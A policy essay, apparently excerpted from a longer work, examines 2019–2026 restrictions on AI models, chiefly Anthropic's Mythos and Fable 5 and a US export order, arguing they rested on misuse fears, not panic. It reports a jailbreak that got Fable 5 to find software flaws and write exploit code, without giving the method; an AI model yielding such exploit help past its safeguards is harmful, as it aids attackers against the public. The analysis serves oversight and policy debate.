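In the main cases since 2019, companies and governments restricted powerful AI models mostly because they feared misuse by a few people. None of them cited public panic in their published reasons. Some had other motives, including rivalry with China and anger at a company's conduct.

### From GPT-2 to Mythos Preview

The first well-known case was GPT-2, a text-writing model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI published only a small version at first because, as *Better Language Models and Their Implications* (2019) explained, people might use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others or automate spam. It then released larger versions in stages, and the full one in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. OpenAI also expected that the public would need to be more sceptical of text online,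 but it treated this as a reason to warn people openly rather than to restrict the model.

Anthropic also cited the risk of misuse when it restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and it had much stronger evidence. It reported that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting to it. Another was in a line of video software that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem. The maintainers had fixed both flaws before Anthropic described them.

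These findings support the first premise of the misuse argument, that the capability makes some great harm substantially easier. They are less informative about how long a restriction could work. Anthropic expected similar capabilities to spread before long, so gated release could only delay wider access. The company tried to use that delay through Project Glasswing, which gave defenders early access, and it promised participants up to $100 million in usage credits.

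Anthropic warned that the consequences for "economies, public safety, and national security" could be severe. The harms it then described were hijacked systems, disrupted operations, stolen data, and attacks on hospitals that put lives at risk. It did not discuss how the public would react to any of these, although "public safety" might include disorder after a long power cut, for example.

In a letter of 13 May to Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, some members of Congress warned that AI could find and exploit software flaws on a scale that existing processes could not handle (Office of Representative Latta, 2026). This concern led them to ask for a plan to deal with the flood of reports and for wider controlled access to AI for trusted defenders.

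In early June Anthropic said that a general release would need safeguards that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had yet built. It released Fable 5 to the public a week later. Work on the safeguards was already well under way. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on them in the month before the launch.

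Fable 5's safeguards covered four subjects, according to Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026). Three were cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, where the fear was plainly misuse. The fourth was distillation, training a smaller model on a larger one's answers to copy its abilities. When a request touched on any of these subjects, an older model answered instead. Users were told about the switch except in cases of distillation. On 11 June, after AI researchers complained, Anthropic apologised and made those switches visible too. A copy without safeguards could help an attacker, but blocking distillation also protects a company from competitors, so this restriction does not belong wholly under misuse.

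### The government's case for the June order

On 12 June, three days after Fable 5 launched, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) reports that his letter required a licence to export Fable 5 or Mythos 5 or transfer them within the United States. The order took effect at once, and Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The government lifted the last controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to the public the next day.

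The main reason officials gave was a jailbreak, a way round a model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. The administration feared that hostile actors would do the same. An official told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own national security systems, perhaps within a few weeks. This is an argument for restricting access temporarily to prevent misuse, much like Anthropic's own argument for Project Glasswing.

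A second reason was concern about Chinese access. Albergotti (2026), in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, quotes a person familiar with the matter as saying that the White House suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. A foreign government might use the model for attacks or try to copy it. Anthropic said the White House had not raised Chinese access in their conversations about the jailbreak and the export controls.

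Officials also blamed Anthropic's conduct. A senior official spoke of the company's "recklessness" in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote that Amodei had refused the administration's request to "fix the jail-break or de-deploy the model", according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic export limits tied to suspected Chinese access*. Another official told Politico that the government had turned to export controls only "after begging them for hours to work with us", as quoted in Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*.

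A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the first call contained no details, only a request to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes, and that the company never refused to fix anything. The two sides therefore agree that the government asked Anthropic to withdraw the model and that Anthropic did not do so voluntarily, but they disagree about whether it also refused to repair the fault.

### How much the jailbreak unlocked

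The strength of the security case depends mostly on what an attacker could have gained. Fox Business reports that Amazon and five other companies found a workaround that gave access to the full hacking abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model. We Got This Covered, citing Politico, reports that a White House official said the National Security Agency had verified Amazon's findings.

Anthropic denied that the jailbreak had exposed any ability unique to its strongest models. On 12 June it said that the government had given it only verbal evidence, and that the flaws it had seen in a demonstration were minor and already known. It later tested other models on the material in Amazon's report and found that three less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. It also tested eight other models on the one exploit, and all of them could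 reproduce it, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's weaker models.

If these tests are right, anyone who wanted to misuse this capability had plenty of substitutes, so the misuse argument fails. But Anthropic was judging its own product. Verification by the National Security Agency would not settle the question either, because the agency could have confirmed that the jailbreak worked without comparing Fable 5 with other models.

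The government could also argue that this jailbreak mattered less than the next one. Anthropic had said that someone would probably eventually find a universal jailbreak that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. An official who learned of a bypass within three days of the launch might reasonably have wondered how long that would take. Anthropic replied that recalling a model over every narrow jailbreak would force developers to stop releasing new models almost entirely. That is a good objection to the standard the government seemed to be applying, but it does not show that this model was safe.

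The order was also poorly suited to preventing misuse in general. It applied only to foreign nationals, so an American criminal could have kept using Fable 5 if the company had found a way to check passports. A ban by nationality makes more sense as a defence against foreign governments, but it would have done little to stop anyone already evading the rules, since Anthropic did not allow access from China even before the order.

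The dispute ended with a much narrower measure. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests, and said it stopped the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. It also blocked more harmless requests during routine programming. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that on 26 June Lutnick found there were "appropriate safeguards" to let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5 again. Bove puts their number at over 100 American companies and federal agencies. Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, citing Anthropic's agreement to detect and address security risks, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026).

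These accounts do not explain why the classifier could not have been introduced first, while Fable 5 was still running. According to the government, Anthropic's refusal had ruled that out.

### What security experts objected to

Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, organised an open letter asking the administration to reverse the order. It gathered more than 80 signatures in its first weekend. Fortune (2026) counted over 125 on 16 June, including the cryptographer Bruce Schneier and Vinh Nguyen, a former AI officer at the National Security Agency. By then, Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) had reported nearly 150.

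The letter accepted that AI had made it much easier to find and exploit flaws. It said Anthropic's models were "quite good" at this but "not uniquely good", and that Chinese models with open weights were only months behind. It argued that taking the best tools away from defenders therefore did harm without removing the danger. "They've set a precedent that American models can't do defensive security research," Stamos told Axios. The signatories were disputing the misuse argument's premises about whether attackers had substitutes and how much harm the restriction did.

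The order had drawbacks for other people too. Anthropic said that hundreds of millions of people had been able to use the model. Al Carns, a British MP and former armed forces minister, complained that British hospitals had been piloting it when a foreign government switched it off. Nobody seems to have measured the harm to patients or businesses, and a suspension of less than three weeks may have done little. But several European politicians concluded that they could not rely on American models, and this loss of trust may last longer.

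Raffi Krikorian, the chief technology officer of Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, thought the procedure was a bigger problem than the restriction. In *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, he wrote that the government had published no threshold that the model had crossed and no technical finding. Anthropic had no way to contest the scope of the order, and nobody independent reviewed it. Anthropic said the only evidence was a verbal account of a narrow jailbreak, Sacks said the company had refused to patch it, and outsiders could not tell who was right.

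Some secrecy was justifiable, because a detailed description of a jailbreak would help people use it. This does not explain why there was no threshold or appeal. A government can publish the standard it applies, and let a company challenge a decision in private, without revealing how the safeguards failed.

The law firm Greenberg Traurig calls the order the first known American use of export controls of this kind. Export controls usually apply when goods, software or technical information cross a border, but Fable 5 stayed on American servers and answered questions sent from abroad. Reddie explains that the order seems to rest on the idea of a "deemed export", in which giving a foreigner access to controlled technology counts as exporting it, even inside the United States. Whether existing law clearly supports that reading is still debatable.

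Krikorian doubted that the order had made anyone safer, although he accepted that the threat was real and that export controls could gain some time. He pointed to tests by Britain's AI Security Institute in which Mythos Preview completed a simulated cyberattack in three of ten tries and GPT-5.5 did so in two. With so few tries, chance could easily account for one extra success. The tests also used the April model, Mythos Preview, so they cannot show how Mythos 5 compared with its rivals in June.

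Krikorian makes a stronger argument from the figures on repairs. By late May Anthropic had disclosed 1,596 flaws in 281 open-source projects, and their maintainers had patched 97, or about 6 per cent. He concluded that the main problem was a shortage of people to sort and fix flaws, which a ban on foreign users did nothing to relieve. The same figures could also support restricting access, because about 1,500 known flaws still had no patch and an attacker with a similar model might find them too. Krikorian says that most were not working exploits, which reduces the risk but does not remove it.

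Anthropic agreed with part of his criticism. It admitted that governments had no agreed standard for when to act on a jailbreak, and began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft would score a jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easily people can find it. All four criteria measure the danger from an attacker, and the score does not include how the public might react to the news.

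### The PHP emergency of October 2026

In October 2026 the owners of millions of websites faced something close to the emergency that Anthropic had warned about in April. Researchers using AI had found two critical flaws in PHP, the programming language behind about 70 per cent of websites. The flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, could let attackers run their own code on a web server without logging in. Malwarebytes' *PHP2Shell* (2026) warned that attackers might then steal data, alter pages or leave themselves a hidden way back in.

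The PHP team announced that it would release fixes at 14:00 UTC on 21 October. By then, according to a post quoted in *PHP2Shell* (Tsai, 2026), rumours were circulating that working attacks had leaked. *Your website probably runs PHP. Get it patched today* (Heaton, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to update immediately and to consider taking systems offline if they could not. TechRadar's *PHP security crisis* listed affected sites, including Wikipedia and the Internet Archive, and the BBC temporarily limited access to its site. Closing a website until it is repaired is a precaution rather than a sign of panic, and it caused readers fairly little inconvenience.

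*PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Amazon found an attempt to exploit PHP2Shell dated 17 October, four days before the public announcement, and that mass activity began soon after the fixes came out. *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (SC Media UK) reports that by the morning of 26 October a laboratory in Delft had recorded more than 50,000 attack requests from over 600 addresses in 70 countries.

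Very few of the attacks worked. A researcher at the AI company Perplexity recorded 35 successful break-ins on decoy servers, but his setup made the attack unusually easy. The security company Palo Alto Networks withdrew a statement linking the flaws to a breach at a European government agency. On 26 October there was still no confirmed public report of a successful attack on a real organisation. By 3 December the question in one headline was whether the episode had been a real emergency or "mass hysteria" (Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*).

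As with the bombing forecasts, the precautions could be credited with preventing the disaster. They must have helped, because a patched server is safe from these two flaws, but Arghire notes that many servers were running outdated versions of PHP, so attackers still had plenty of targets. The security specialist Adrian Sanabria thought defenders had been lucky, because the flaws were very difficult to exploit and none of the publicly available attack programs seemed to work. At least two security companies had apparently built working attacks and kept them private. One of these reportedly succeeded against ordinary server configurations, so the original fear had some basis.

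The authorities were far more open than British officials had been in the 1930s. Government agencies issued urgent public warnings, and the PHP team announced the fix before it was ready. But PHP's developers withheld technical details. When asked whether a certain stopgap would be enough, one developer said only that updating was the sole remedy and added, "I sadly know too much." Such details can help an attacker, so the reason for withholding them is the risk of misuse. A general warning helps an attacker much less and lets everyone else prepare.

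### Powers in the bills before Congress

The PHP flaws did not lead to an order like the one in June, but Congress was considering giving the government clearer power to issue one. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three major proposals, none of which had become law. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Schiff's bill would require approval before a company released an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would also let the government limit how fast models' capabilities grow.

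A statute could address Krikorian's complaint if it defined what counts as dangerous and set out how a company can appeal. It might not help in an emergency that came soon, because most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would not take effect for 18 months.

The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. This reflects a fear that a model might do harm no user asked for, which is different from a fear of misuse or panic. Senator Bernie Sanders, who wants to ban superintelligent AI, went further in early December and called AI a "national emergency", Newsweek reported. An emergency can justify drastic powers even if no one assumes that the public will panic.

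### How often panic appears among the reasons

The table sorts the main reasons that companies and officials gave for the restrictions of 2019 and 2026. It leaves out the bills, which are not in force.

| Restriction | Reason given | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Staged release of GPT-2, 2019 | Fake news, impersonation and spam | Misuse |
| Gated release of Mythos Preview, April 2026 | More frequent and destructive cyberattacks | Misuse |
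| Fable 5's blocks, June 2026 | Help with hacking, dangerous biology and chemistry | Misuse |
| Fable 5's block on distillation, June 2026 | Copying of the model's abilities | Other |
| Order of 12 June 2026 | A jailbreak that hostile actors might use | Misuse |
| The same order | Government systems not yet strengthened against attack | Misuse |
| The same order | Suspected access by a China-linked group | Other, partly misuse |
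| The same order | Anthropic's alleged refusal to cooperate | Other |

Five of the eight reasons concern misuse, three mainly concern something else, and none concerns public panic. Someone else might classify them differently, for example by counting the suspicion about China as misuse, but there would still be none about panic.

Examples from banks and planning exercises are just as hard to find. JPMorganChase joined Project Glasswing to look for flaws in software. Fox Business attributes the US Treasury's role in the talks about the June order to its knowledge of computing power and markets, so that role need not reflect a worry about bank runs. The British test of AI-written rumours about banks showed how someone might misuse AI to start a run, but stopping that person would not require any restriction on frightened customers.

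Governments do not always publish their real reasons. Titmuss found much of the evidence that British officials feared panic in government papers then closed to the public, and comparable American papers from 2026 may stay closed for many years. But the Home Secretary openly used this fear to justify his Air Raid Precautions Bill in 1937. If fear of panic were as important to AI policy now, some official would probably have said so publicly.

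The way the restrictions ended also fits the stated reasons. Anthropic released a public version of Mythos once it thought its safeguards were good enough, and the government lifted its order after the company blocked the reported jailbreak. There is no sign that anyone asked whether the public was ready, which officials worried about panic would have wanted to know.

When writers did mention panic in 2026, they usually meant panic among experts. The Stimson Center said the debate about AI had taken on "an edge of panic" since the release of Mythos Preview, and blamed a media frenzy that the administration's response had made worse. Irei's question about hysteria was whether the cybersecurity industry had overreacted. These complaints are closer to the idea of elite panic than to the British forecasts, but they are no better supported. Giving a company 90 minutes to withdraw a model is hasty,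 but haste alone does not show that officials acted out of acute fear.

In June, according to Krikorian, the administration barred the government's AI testing unit from publishing while officials were carrying out the order. The ban remains unexplained. Officials may have wanted to avoid alarming people, but they may equally have wanted to keep information from attackers or to prevent the unit from contradicting them in public.

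## What the record can and cannot say about AI access

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research and teaching group fast.ai, has used research on panic in an argument about access to AI. In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), he replied to a white paper that proposed safety standards, and possibly licences, for the most capable models. Howard thought such rules would fail. He argued that a model is a general-purpose tool, like a computer or a pen, so its developer cannot guarantee that nobody will use it to do harm. The developer could come close only by keeping the model from the public and offering a narrow service instead. In his view, the few people with full access would then be far more powerful than everyone else, and others would try to steal the model.

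### From elite panic to open models

Howard brings in elite panic when he asks what would happen if everybody had the best models. His reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. Elites tend to assume that ordinary people behave badly in disasters, and they are wrong.
2. Most people would likewise use powerful AI to create things and to protect others.
3. If everybody has the best models, defenders will therefore greatly outnumber attackers.
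4. So open models make society safer than restricted ones do.

The Blitz and later disasters support the first step fairly well. The second is plausible, although people sharing water in a tunnel is weak evidence of what someone will do alone at a computer. The conclusion does not follow from the third step. Howard admits that some people will try to hurt others, and answers that "most people are not Bad Guys". But a large majority of defenders helps only if they can stop the minority or repair the damage, and evidence about how crowds behave does not show whether they can.

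His worries about theft and concentrated power do not depend on elite panic, so they survive this objection.

### Ten people in ten million

Anthropic's Dario Amodei starts from the few people Howard's argument leaves out. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he argues that killing on a huge scale takes both motive and ability, and that the two seldom go together. Someone able to release a plague is probably a highly trained biologist with a good career and a lot to lose. A disturbed loner who wants to kill strangers usually lacks the skill, but a powerful enough AI could supply it. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "apocalyptic residual" for people who would destroy civilisation even at a high cost to themselves.

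Some invented numbers show how little the decency of the majority settles. Suppose that ten million people use a model and that one in 100,000 of them wants to cause a disaster, which makes 100 people. Without the model, one in a thousand of those has the skill, so the expected number of people both able and willing is 0.1. With the model, one in ten can manage it, and the expected number rises to ten, or one user in a million. If users act independently, the probability that at least one of them is able and willing is

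$$1-(1-10^{-6})^{10{,}000{,}000}\approx 1-e^{-10}\approx 0.99995.$$

Howard would be right about 999,990 users in every million, and an attack would still be almost certain.

Panic works differently because the harm depends on how many people join in. In the earlier example of a bank run, waiting became a mistake only once about a third of the depositors withdrew. Ten frightened customers among ten million would make no difference to a large bank. If every depositor were frightened, reassuring three-quarters of them would prevent the run. But stopping three-quarters of the ten attackers would leave an expected 2.5, and the chance of at least one attack would still be about 92 per cent. To bring that chance below 10 per cent, a control would have to stop 99 attackers in 100. A control against misuse therefore has to be much more effective than one against panic, even though far fewer people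 need to act for misuse to cause harm.

A sceptic can use the same arithmetic. Amodei thinks the best objection to his argument is that people who could use a model to kill may not do so. Most disturbed people may lack the patience for months of careful work, and a germ may infect the attacker. If only one in a hundred of the able and willing persisted, the expected number of attackers would fall from ten to 0.1, the same as under the very strict control. Amodei considers this flimsy protection, since terrorists can be patient and the motive "only has to materialize once".

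The model's own contribution matters just as much. The example assumes that a model makes a willing person a hundred times more likely to have the ability. Amodei reports that by mid-2025 Anthropic's measurements suggested that models might be doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several relevant areas. That would raise the expected number from 0.1 to 0.2 or 0.3, a worrying but much smaller increase. In 2024 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor found little evidence that open language models helped attackers at all. In Princeton Engineering's *Is AI too dangerous to release openly?*, they cited a RAND experiment in which people with such models did no better at planning biological weapons than people with only the internet. Models have improved a great deal since then, so measuring their contribution now requires new tests of this kind, which the record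 of London in 1940 cannot replace.

The defenders Howard describes could also reduce the risk. If they stopped 99 of every 100 attempts, open access would be as safe as the strict control. Open access is therefore as safe only if giving everyone the model improves the defence enough to make up for the extra attackers. Whether it does probably varies by field. A software patch protects everyone who installs it, whereas Amodei expects biological attack to stay easier than defence.

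### Three kinds of control

The panic argument and its five premises fit some controls on AI much better than others. They fit poorly when a developer blocks a dangerous capability. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Chinese company Moonshot removed hacking material from the model's training data before releasing its weights. The company acted amid fears that more autonomous AI would make hacking much worse (Baptista, 2026, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*). That reason does not depend on anybody panicking. A critic could reasonably ask how much safer the change made the model, but the wartime evidence has no bearing on that question.

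Withholding a warning is the opposite case. If a developer discovers that its model can disable the payment systems of several banks, and officials ask it to keep quiet to avoid alarming the public, all five premises matter. The British evidence counts against at least two of them. Londoners seldom panicked under bombing, and at Bethnal Green secrecy about new rockets contributed to the alarm. A bank run is an exception, because calm people acting on true information can cause one, but officials can deal with that by preparing a deposit guarantee before the announcement.

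If officials withhold only the method of attack, they are trying to prevent misuse, and the Blitz is not evidence about that risk. But secrecy to prevent misuse is sometimes hard to separate from secrecy to prevent panic. Bostrom imagines a history in which the physicist Leo Szilard discovers in 1933 that anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. To persuade colleagues not to publish, Szilard has to tell them why, which spreads the secret further. In a case like this, even a general warning might help an attacker, so fear of misuse could justify withholding the warning, even though fear of panic could not.

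A government might also suspend a service that many people rely on, as the US government in effect did in June 2026. Officials might do so because they thought the public was about to panic, or hesitate because they expected the service's users to panic if they lost it. The Iberian blackout suggests that most people would cope without an AI service for a few days, since they coped with losing electricity and telephones. The wartime evidence is a weaker guide to the harm from a suspension, because an AI user can often switch to another model, whereas people evicted from the tunnel at Ramsgate might have had nowhere as safe to go. A hospital that has built its work around one model may be closer to their position.

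The table rates how strongly the wartime evidence bears on each premise. The ratings assume that the developer blocks a capability because it fears misuse, and that officials withhold a warning because they fear panic.

| Premise | Blocking a capability | Withholding a warning | Suspending a service |
|---|---|---|---|
| A shock is coming | Not at all | Not at all | Not at all |
| Many people will panic | Premise not needed | Strongly, against it | Weakly, against it |
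| Their panic will do great harm | Premise not needed | Weakly, partly for it | Weakly |
| The control will reduce the harm | Not at all | Fairly strongly, against it | Weakly |
| The control costs less than the harm | Weakly | Fairly strongly, against it | Weakly |

The top row is the same throughout because we can't infer anything about an AI model's abilities from the size of the German air force. The third row is weak because it rests almost entirely on the crush at Bethnal Green.

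### Where the cordon is a poor analogy

The main objection to the police cordon, that it would have kept families under the bombs, does not apply to controls on AI access. The cordon would have confined people who were in danger, whereas an access control limits something that may be the source of the danger and does not necessarily make the people it excludes less safe. If a company refuses to explain how to grow a pathogen, a curious user loses some knowledge but is no more likely to fall ill. A rule about who may buy explosives would be a closer comparison.

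Denying access to AI is more like refusing people air-raid shelter when defenders need the same tool as attackers. Krikorian reports that the Firefox team used early access to Mythos Preview to fix 271 bugs in a single release. A team without such a model would leave its users exposed to flaws that an attacker with a similar model could find.

Project Glasswing resembles the shelter policy of 1939, which allowed for bomb-proof shelters only at key points and vital services. Anthropic's first partners in the project were mostly large technology companies. In *Beyond Glasswing* (2026), Shaun Ee and Jam Kraprayoon, who research AI and security, warn that hospitals, water companies and port authorities often run vital systems but spend too little on security. A shortage of skilled human attackers used to give these organisations some protection, but cheap AI attacks could take it away.

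But an AI model, unlike a shelter, can also help attackers. A model that finds a flaw in Firefox for its developers can find the same flaw for a thief. Defenders can also benefit from a model they don't have, because someone else can run it on their code and send them the repair. Most Firefox users benefited from Mythos Preview this way.

The effect of restricting access also depends on whether other tools can do the same work. *Model Panic*, from the R Street Institute, an American think tank that favours limited government, reports that two security firms, Vidoc and Aisle, achieved results comparable to those of Mythos by running several older open models on the same code. If so, both attackers and defenders outside Project Glasswing had capable tools. The institute uses this as an argument against restriction, but such alternatives reduce the harm of restricting access as well as the benefit.

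### Resilience against restriction

The Stimson Center argued in June 2026 that governments should focus mainly on resilience, meaning the ability to withstand attacks and recover from them. It accepted that Mythos was dangerous and that restricting it for a time may have been right, but it objected to treating restriction as a long-term solution when one researcher estimated that open models were only six to nine months behind. It wanted faster patching and ways to detect break-ins without already knowing the flaw they exploit. By then, the Trump administration had proposed cutting $700 million from the main civilian cybersecurity agency's 2027 budget.

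Kapoor and Narayanan give a more general reason in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. Restriction relies on a single chokepoint, so one leak or one cheaper training method can defeat it, whereas resilience spreads the defences across society. They point out that programs for finding software flaws had outperformed unaided humans for years before language models arrived. Those programs were free for anybody to download and became standard tools for defenders. They concede that earlier transitions of this kind were painful, and that for a while teenagers could bring down leading websites.

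The case for delay is that defenders can use the time. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, calls the gap between the first appearance of a capability and its general availability an "adaptation buffer". In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), she argues that a rule aimed at the most advanced models can apply to just the few companies with enormous computing centres, while a rule aimed at a fixed level of ability, such as being able to help a novice attack a power grid, has to cover more and more people. What needs such a centre today may run on a good gaming computer in a couple of years. Toner therefore favours short delays and opposes holding such abilities back indefinitely. She admits that her approach could fail if AI advances very fast.

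Measurements of open models support her on both cost and time. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that the best open models it tested were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) reports that, on tasks both models solved every time, the open model DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task and the closed model Opus 4.5 cost $12.50.

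A few months may be too short for the repairs. By late May, maintainers had patched only about 6 per cent of the flaws Anthropic had disclosed. Even if they did all of that in one month, the rest would take more than 15 months at the same rate. The pace might pick up, and many of the flaws may not matter much. But a delay of four to seven months looks useful only if somebody also pays for more people to do the repairs.

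Ee and Kraprayoon make the same point with China's experience of Covid-19. Strict controls kept the virus out for about two years, but the vaccines were weaker than Western ones and too few elderly people took them, so many people died when the controls ended. They want governments to decide which defenders need help first, turn models into tools that a water company can use, and send engineers to install them. Britain similarly had a year's delay before the Blitz, but the authorities used much of it to prepare for mass casualties and were unready for the people made homeless.

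The best argument for delay concerns open weights. Once people have downloaded a model, nobody can recall all the copies, as *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains, and the developer cannot make users install a correction. A developer can therefore end a delay at any time but cannot undo a release. A July 2026 article in Tech Policy Press, *Is Open Source AI Really the Dangerous Path*, questions how much the power to revoke access achieves. It probably achieves little if equally capable weights are already public, and a good deal if they are not.

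The fact that publishing a model's weights can't be undone justifies a delay only if somebody uses the time to test or repair the model. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that publication would do 1,000 units of harm, and that the public loses 10 units of benefit for each month of waiting. Over six months of testing, the public loses 60 units. If the tests would catch four dangerous models out of five, they prevent an expected 80 units of harm, so waiting is worthwhile. If nobody tests or repairs anything, the public still loses the 60 units and the danger is only postponed. If a rival is about to publish an equivalent model, even good tests will prevent very little harm.

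The two sides therefore disagree less than they seem to. *Beyond the Binary*, a 2026 paper on open models, argues that preparedness should reinforce AI governance rather than replace it, which is compatible with both the Stimson Center's concession and Toner's short delays. The two sides differ mainly on how long a restriction should last and whether it will divert money and attention from repairs. Budget cuts at a time of restriction suggest that the Stimson Center is right to worry about this diversion.

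### Rough numbers and their authority

The figure of fifty casualties per ton began as a rough estimate, and departments treated it as more authoritative as they passed it along. Something similar could easily happen to figures about AI. The Stimson Center puts the lag of open models at six to nine months, Ee and Kraprayoon at about eight, and AISI at four to seven. AISI's figure comes from two models and covers only hacking. AISI also warns that it does not predict whether open models will match the sudden jump that Mythos Preview made. An official who took "four to seven months" from a briefing and used it to set the length of every restriction would repeat the planners' mistake.

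Such figures can also be too low. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) reports the institute's November 2025 estimate that the length of hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February the institute had shortened this to 4.7 months, and two new models then exceeded both trends. At the first rate the tasks become almost three times as long in a year, and at the second almost six times. The British forecasts therefore don't justify marking down every alarming number. Officials should record where a number came from, when, and how uncertain it is, and replace it when a better one is available, which the ARP Department may never have done with the figures from Barcelona.

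Estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe have much weaker foundations. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor explain that a sound probability needs either a record of similar events, which car insurers have, or an exact model, which poker players have. Forecasters of AI catastrophe have neither, and their estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. By this standard the figure of fifty casualties per ton was respectable, since it came from real raids, but it still misled people who extrapolated too far from it. Reassuring estimates deserve the same suspicion. Howard supported his claim that "we have time" with an estimate that transformative AI had less than a 1 per cent chance of arriving by 2043, which already looks far too confident.

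A planner can still use a poorly known probability by trying its whole plausible range. Suppose the chance of a disaster is between 0.1 and 10 per cent, the harm would be 1,000 units, and a control would remove half of it. The expected benefit is then between 0.5 and 50 units. If the control's drawbacks total 0.2 units, it is worth having anywhere in the range, and if they total 100, it never is. The decision depends on the probability, which people are largely guessing, only if the drawbacks total between 0.5 and 50 units.

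### Whether to wait for proof

Someone may reply that waiting for good evidence could be disastrous. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper by researchers at Google DeepMind, describes an "evidence dilemma": measures taken early rest on little evidence and are more likely to backfire, but when the potential harms are severe, waiting for conclusive evidence is too dangerous. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) gives the ozone hole and global warming as examples of damage that scientists predicted before anyone had detected it. By contrast, *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier*, a 2025 article in AI Frontiers, argues that restrictions should be a last resort and require confident evidence.

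The reply is right that proof is too high a standard, but a measure should require more evidence the more burdensome it is and the harder it is to undo. A doubtful forecast justified spare hospital beds, but it would not have justified a closed cordon. Similarly, a government can pay for software repairs on very little evidence, because the repairs are useful whatever happens. It needs more evidence to hold back one model for a month, and much more to outlaw open weights. Kapoor and Narayanan would also require more evidence when a measure anticipates harm that has not yet occurred, burdens people who are not responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. The June order arguably did all three.

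The ozone example also shows that a good prediction should lead people to look for the damage, as this one did. British officials rarely looked for evidence of the panic they forecast, although Barcelona was being bombed during much of their planning.

### Tests for an emergency control

A government that imposes an emergency control on AI should state who would do what harm and how the control would stop them. The police cordon of 1931 would have failed this test, since it is still unclear whether the police were to keep people in or help them leave in good order. With AI, it is most important that the government say whether it fears the public or an attacker. An official who writes only that a model "threatens public safety" could mean either, and nobody can tell what evidence would be relevant.

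The evidence for restricting access to AI should fit the way it is expected to cause harm. The best evidence about misuse compares people who have the model with people who have only the alternatives. If officials fear panic instead, they should point to what people did in comparable emergencies. The British planners had little more than "instinctive opinion". Some evidence about misuse must stay secret, but the government can still say what kind of test it ran and how large the effect was.

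After the June order, Krikorian asked for a published threshold. A single score on a hacking test would be a poor one. Bostrom points out that the more destructive an attack would be, the harder it can be to carry out and still count as a serious vulnerability, so a threshold should combine destructiveness and ease. It should also depend on the defences in place. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) explains that the same model may be above the danger threshold in one society and below it in a more resilient one. A model too dangerous to release in April might therefore be acceptable in October if people have repaired the systems it could attack.

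For this reason a control needs an expiry date. If the purpose is to give defenders time, the government should say what they will do with it and how long that will take. The control should lapse unless officials renew it with fresh evidence. An expiry date also limits the damage from an outdated number, because officials have to review it. However, while the government can let a ban on publishing weights expire, it cannot undo their publication.

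Finally, somebody other than the official who imposed the control should review it. Krikorian wanted a written reason, a way to contest the decision and an independent check. The reviewer should hear from the people the control harms, including defenders who have lost a tool. The reviewer should also ask whether a less restrictive measure would work, as better sirens and sanitation might have at Ramsgate.

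Even in an emergency, officials have time to write down a mechanism and a date, and the review can follow while the restriction is in force. A government could then impose a 30-day restriction on fairly weak evidence, as long as renewing it required better evidence.
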